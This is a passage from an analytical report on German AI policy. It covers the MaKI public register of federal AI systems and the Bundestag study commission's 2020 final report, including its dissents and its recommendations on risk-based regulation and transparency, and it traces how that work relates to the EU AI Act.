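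Germany does have a public transparency register, the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten (MaKI, roughly "marketplace of AI possibilities"), where authorities can also find systems to reuse. The federal ministry for digital affairs and state modernisation (BMDS) shows in *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten* (2026) that users can open a profile of each system, filter the full list and export it as a spreadsheet. The government says that the register also shows the risk classes of federal systems. Janze, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten*, describe it as a register for federal, state and municipal systems, and five of Germany's sixteen states took part in a pilot.

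The authorities themselves supply the information in the register. Under rules published by Digitalakademie@bw (2025), a training body for digital administration in Baden-Württemberg, staff enter the systems of their own ministry, authority or municipality. A second administrator responsible for the same ministry or municipality then approves the entry. Two people are more likely to catch mistakes than one, but nobody outside has to confirm that the description is correct.

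Lemke and colleagues called the register voluntary and asked whether the government planned a complete and compulsory one. The government did not answer yes or no, but referred to entry rules that the ministries had agreed on, which allow exceptions for security and secrecy. It also said it could not list every AI component in use, because even firewalls and word processors now contain AI.

This is one reason why a current total is hard to give. The latest figure in the parliamentary exchanges is "over 200", from 2024. In its printed answers of 2025 and 2026, the government gave no new total and referred members of parliament to MaKI. Counting the register's entries would still miss the exempted systems and any that authorities had failed to enter.

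The gaps are largest in security. In 2025 the government refused to answer most questions about AI in federal law enforcement, the intelligence services and the defence ministry, even in classified form. It argued, for instance, that anyone who knew which commercial data an intelligence service bought could tamper with them before the purchase. That danger is plausible, but the refusal leaves outsiders least able to check the use of AI in the field where the project group was most divided. The government said it was still working on a planned office, known as ABOS, to assess the algorithms of security authorities, which could provide some internal control.

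In August 2026 the government addressed the limits of automated decisions again, this time in reply to the AfD. In the Deutscher Bundestag's *Kriterien und Grenzen für den Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz bei Verwaltungsentscheidungen des Bundes* (2026), it named section 35a and the AI Act's list of prohibited practices as the main limits but did not list areas closed to AI. It required authorities to keep AI-supported work traceable, give reasons for it and document it in the files. Staff must check every result, and a human always has final responsibility. The government referred people who want to challenge a decision to the existing rules on administrative procedure and court action, and did not mention a separate right to have a human handle the case.

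The AfD also asked how the government would prevent officials from simply approving what the software suggests. The government cited the AI Act's article on human oversight and gave no measures of its own. Asked what studies and legal opinions it had on the limits of AI-based decisions, it answered in an annex for official use only, so the public cannot see there whether anyone has carried out the study of officials' behaviour that the commission considered decisive in 2020.

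## What did the final report say about regulation, transparency and the public good?

The final report, printed paper 19/23700 of 28 October 2020, opens with a short version and describes the commission's mandate and working methods. Its main part begins with the general report (Mantelbericht), which covers matters common to all fields, from data and law to ethics, energy use and the pandemic. The reports of the six project groups follow. The commission and its groups held 94 sittings, according to Schröder and Röspel. According to the English summary published by the Bundestag (2020), Covid-19 moved the later sittings largely online and ended plans for focus groups and a trip to Russia and Finland.

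### Who dissented

Members attached 71 dissenting opinions and 6 replies to the report, almost two dissents for each of the 38 members, although Kolbe had praised the commission in advance for seeking consensus. A dissent can be about a single recommendation, so the count doesn't show how deep the disagreements were.

Footnotes in the summary list who signed three dissents, two of them from the CDU/CSU, the largest group in parliament. Eight CDU/CSU members of parliament and six experts objected to the summary's chapter on data and to the general report's recommendations on law. In both texts, the commission advised keeping the balance that the GDPR had struck between data protection and innovation. Where the GDPR's rules were unclear for AI, it wanted to try codes of conduct and certification first, review them after five years and legislate if necessary.

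Data protection had already divided project group 1, on the economy. Its interim summary, published by the Bundestag in December 2019, listed hurdles to collecting and processing personal data among the problems holding back European AI. A footnote recorded that the SPD and the Greens did not see data protection as an obstacle. On this point, the final text was closer to the SPD's position than to the summary. The CDU/CSU may have had a different recommendation in mind, though, such as the possible new offence of de-anonymising data.

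Twelve people signed the second CDU/CSU dissent, which concerned the chapter on people and society and the media group's recommendations on media markets. The most likely cause is the commission's recommendation of a digital tax on the AI-based services of platforms and social networks to preserve media diversity. In the third dissent, from Die Linke, Petra Sitte, Jessica Tatti and the expert member Florian Butollo objected to the chapter on business and work.

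No SPD member signed any of the three, but this doesn't settle whether Esken signed one of the others. She did not speak when the plenary debated the report on 5 November. The Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020) lists fifteen speakers, four of them from the SPD: Röspel, Korkmaz-Emre, Mohrs and Kolbe, who opened the debate.

### Special rules for risky uses

The commission began its discussion of regulation by pointing out that existing law already applies to AI. A company that uses a learning system to choose between job applicants has to comply with data protection law and the General Equal Treatment Act, and respect the works council's rights. A manufacturer that builds such a system into a medical device has to follow the EU's rules for medical devices, and product liability law applies if the device injures someone. Esken had made a similar argument in 2018 about human dignity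 and the ban on discrimination.

The study commission mainly wanted any further rules to be European. The European Commission's white paper *Weissbuch Zur Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2020), published in February of that year, had outlined a possible legal framework that distinguished high-risk from low-risk uses. The study commission wanted Germany to help develop this framework into a uniform EU strategy, with certification and approval procedures and voluntary commitments by companies.

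The final report recommended special requirements only for high-risk uses, so that AI in general would not be treated as suspect. If a use created additional risks, lawmakers should extend the sector's existing rules, and the authority already supervising that sector should enforce them. The same image-recognition technique would then face strict requirements in a hospital scanner but hardly any in an app that sorts holiday photos.

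This leaves open who decides what counts as high risk, and when. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended sorting algorithmic systems into five risk levels in advance and banning those in the highest. The digital industry association Bitkom (2019) had warned against a regulatory frenzy and said these proposals went too far. Members of the study commission could not agree on this approach. Project group 2's rules covered only the state, so the study commission recommended risk classes for public bodies such as a benefits office but agreed on none for private companies such as banks.

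If the classes are fixed in advance, developers know which duties will apply before they invest in a product, and inspectors can step in before anyone is harmed. The main objection is that the risk depends on the use, and that a learning system can change after its release. CDU/CSU and SPD raised this objection seven weeks before the final report in *Zukunftstechnologie Künstliche Intelligenz als Erfolgsfaktor für ein starkes und innovatives Europa* (Bundestag printed paper 19/22181, 2020), their motion on the white paper. They wanted the EU to consider the likelihood of harm as well as its severity, and to distinguish between uses within the same sector. They also called for a review of whether two risk levels were enough, taking into account the study commission's forthcoming advice.

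The motion gives more weight to industry's concerns than the commission's general recommendations do. The two groups asked the government to ensure that AI faced, in principle, no higher regulatory hurdles than other technologies. They also found the white paper's term "immaterial harm" too open and wanted a more precise one. A narrow definition could leave out people affected by the problems Esken had described, because someone whom an algorithm unfairly rejects may suffer no injury and no measurable loss.

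The coalition went further than the study commission on liability. It wanted strict liability for operators of high-risk systems, who would have to pay for any damage the AI caused even if they had done nothing wrong. German law already treats the keepers of cars and animals this way. The study commission saw no urgent need for liability rules specific to AI and asked instead for standards that make a system's processes traceable, so that an injured person can prove what happened. Strict liability would help that person more, since she would not have to prove that the operator was at fault. It would also raise the cost of offering useful but risky systems, such as surgical robots.

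The parliamentary group leaders signed the motion, with Rolf Mützenich signing for the SPD. It shows what the SPD group was prepared to support together with the CDU/CSU, but not what Esken thought, even though she was co-leader of the party by then.

### How much people should learn about a decision

The commission wanted transparency duties to rise with how critical a system is in a particular use. For a chatbot, a simple label in plain language would be enough. When a decision based on AI has consequences for people, they should receive enough information to exercise their rights and, if necessary, question the decision.

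An online shop, for instance, would only have to tell customers that they were chatting with a machine. An employer who used AI to screen applicants would have to do more, because a rejected applicant could not judge whether she had grounds for a complaint just from knowing that a program was involved. She would need traceability, meaning some way to find out why the program had ranked her low. The commission also wanted humans to keep making the decisions in personnel matters.

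Traceability is hard to provide, and the commission acknowledged that people often struggle to understand how a learning system behaves. Project group 1 called for more research into explainable AI and wanted developers to check whether an older, more transparent method could do the same job. It also saw promise in hybrid systems, such as those that learn decision trees. A decision tree reaches a result through a series of simple questions, so a person can follow it from start to finish if it is not too large.

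For providers in general, the commission recommended "interessenadäquat" transparency about decisions, meaning transparency appropriate to the interests involved. This could mean telling the rejected applicant why she ranked low, or telling her only what the company's trade secrets allow. In the summary, the commission called for a balance between consumer and business interests, which does not settle the matter either. Esken had left much the same question open in her chapter.

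The commission was firmer about public authorities. If a system's mistakes could do more than trivial harm, the authority would have to disclose what data the system was based on, the type and quality of its input, and which quality criteria applied. This comes close to what Esken had wanted, but it would give outside researchers only a description of the data. They could check whether the description sounded plausible, but could not search the data itself for bias.

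### Which AI deserves public money?

The commission's general aims were for AI to serve human well-being and dignity, benefit society and preserve people's control over their own lives. These aims are so broad that almost any developer could claim to share them.

The commission recommended public funding for AI applications that could help society but would struggle to find a market, and named climate change and social justice as the main areas of public interest. It also proposed "moonshot projects", ambitious publicly funded efforts with a social benefit. Project group 1 suggested smooth simultaneous translation and better diagnosis and treatment that would lengthen life.

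AI also uses a lot of energy. The general report quotes an estimate that training one very large neural network could cause more than 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, about five times a car's lifetime emissions. The commission therefore recommended disclosing the electricity and resources that AI consumes over its life cycle. It also wanted a study of how much carbon AI could save in energy, industry, farming, housing and transport.

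Project group 1 was divided over whether the state should fund only AI that serves the common good. The majority wanted much more public money for start-ups, applied research, infrastructure and the use of AI in smaller companies. Germany planned to spend 3 billion euros by 2025, which the group considered little compared with countries outside Europe. It cited one Chinese city that planned to spend 12.8 billion. A minority held that AI did not deserve support in itself, and that the state should pay only for developing and using AI that serves the common good.

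The interim summary mentions this minority in a footnote but does not name its members. The footnote on data protection names the SPD and the Greens, so the group had no general rule against naming parties. The minority most likely included Die Linke, whose two members in the group, Tatti and Butollo, later dissented from the chapter on business and work. Their dissent is circumstantial evidence, and members from other parties may have agreed with them. Esken was not a member of the group.

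The minority's rule would keep the state from subsidising products that companies would build anyway. But it is hard to apply to basic research, whose later uses nobody knows. Officials would also have to decide whether software that helps a small factory waste less steel serves the public or only the factory's owner. The group's final text recommended support for uses that promise a benefit to society *or* sustainable economic value. It added that funding should favour uses with social value, but a ministry could still use the first recommendation to justify supporting almost any commercially successful product.

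### Schröder's comparison with the union's demands

Schröder, a trade unionist whom the SPD had named as an expert, had reason to look for union successes in the report. Of the 21 union demands in his traffic-light table, he marked 15 green, 4 yellow for partial agreement and 2 red for none.

The two red marks are for state-funded part-time leave for training and for whistleblower protection. The four yellow marks are for a fair distribution of work, stronger social insurance to which platform companies would also contribute, a legal right to lifelong training, and a data protection law specifically for employees. These six demands are among the most concrete on the list, and most would cost employers or the state money.

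Some of Schröder's green marks are generous. He gave one to the demand that AI be transparent and demonstrably controllable at all times, although the report acknowledges that people often cannot follow how learning systems behave. He gave another to the demand that AI create more jobs than it destroys, although a commission cannot ensure that.

According to the Bundestag's summary, the government must work towards a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, in a way that allows as many states as possible to take part. This makes his green mark for a ban easier to defend than the dispute in project group 2 suggests.

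### How others received the report

On the day of publication, Bitkom (2020) praised the report as a mammoth work that gave a unique overview of AI and would be a lasting reference. Bitkom had good reason to be satisfied, because the commission had not endorsed the general risk classes that the association opposed. Bitkom was also not a fully independent judge, because Susanne Dehmel of its management was an expert member of the commission and signed both CDU/CSU dissents.

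Bavaria's digital minister, Judith Gerlach, also welcomed the results. In the Bavarian government's *Gerlach zu Enquete-Kommission „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2020), she called the opportunities gigantic and asked for clear rules and openness to the technology. The commission had said much the same but left open how strict the rules should be for most private uses.

Hoffmann (2020) was less impressed. In *Nicht besonders clever*, published in the left-wing weekly *Jungle World*, she argued that the commission had found no convincing answers to the questions AI raises for journalism, where programs write some articles and algorithms influence what readers see. The commission did have some answers on the influence of algorithms. Besides the digital tax, it wanted legal limits on the personal data that parties and platforms may use to target political advertising. It also opposed the uncontrolled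 use of upload filters, which block material before anyone can see it, for decisions that depend on context. These measures address the power of platforms but would do little for journalists replaced by software.

The title of a comment in the journal *Wirtschaftsinformatik & Management* raised the broader worry that AI might be a Trojan horse for democracy and personal freedom (*Ist die künstliche Intelligenz (KI) ein trojanisches Pferd für Demokratie und persönliche Freiheit?*). The commission's response was that society must shape the technology democratically. It called AI a powerful tool, but only a tool, and said that parliament and government still had to find political solutions to social problems.

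### From the white paper to the AI Act

The commission focused on systems that were already in use or realistic within a few years. It said that no AI came close to human abilities and that one was very unlikely to do so in the short or medium term. In the SPD parliamentary group's statement on the day of publication, Röspel said the commission had also tried to make the debate more objective, because AI frightens many people. By 2026, general-purpose models could write complex software, prove research-level theorems and converse on almost any subject. This makes it harder to regulate AI by use, since the same model can draft a letter, rank job applicants and advise a patient.

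The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for the providers of such models. Its other rules combine the approaches of the Data Ethics Commission and the study commission by fixing risk categories in advance but defining them mainly by use. The act bans a few practices and imposes strict duties on listed uses such as selecting job applicants, scoring credit and deciding on public benefits. Chatbots must generally carry a notice, and most other systems face few new duties. In many high-risk cases, people can demand an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them, which is close to what the study commission wanted.

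The act also allows for sector rules. Its full title, quoted in Botta's *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), an expert statement for the Bundestag, lists earlier laws that it amends, including those on aircraft, road vehicles, ships and railways. The special requirements for AI in these products are to come mainly through those laws. National authorities enforce most of the act, as the coalition had preferred in 2020, but an AI Office within the European Commission supervises general-purpose models.

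Article 27 of the AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using them. In a statement for the German AI association to the Bundestag's digital committee, Kilian (2024) explained that these users have to set out how humans will oversee the system, what risks it poses to the people affected and what they will do if harm occurs. The duty applies to public authorities and to companies that use AI to assess credit or price health insurance, two of Esken's main examples in 2018. The act contains no liability rules like those the coalition had asked for, and in 2025 the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability.

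Germany also needs a national law to carry out the act. The Bundestag's digital committee held a public hearing on the government's draft on 23 March 2026. When Die Linke introduced a motion for further measures against the risks of AI, the SPD replied that the draft would achieve the motion's central aims and that European developments had made the motion obsolete, according to a Bundestag committee report. The Greens considered the dangers named in the motion real, while the AfD said the motion would slow competition and innovation.

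Another paper printed by the Bundestag calls the AI Act a step in the right direction that falls far short of preventing harm. It also warns of the "AI omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in 2025. The proposals included delaying the duties for high-risk uses. Most of these duties had been due to apply from August 2026.
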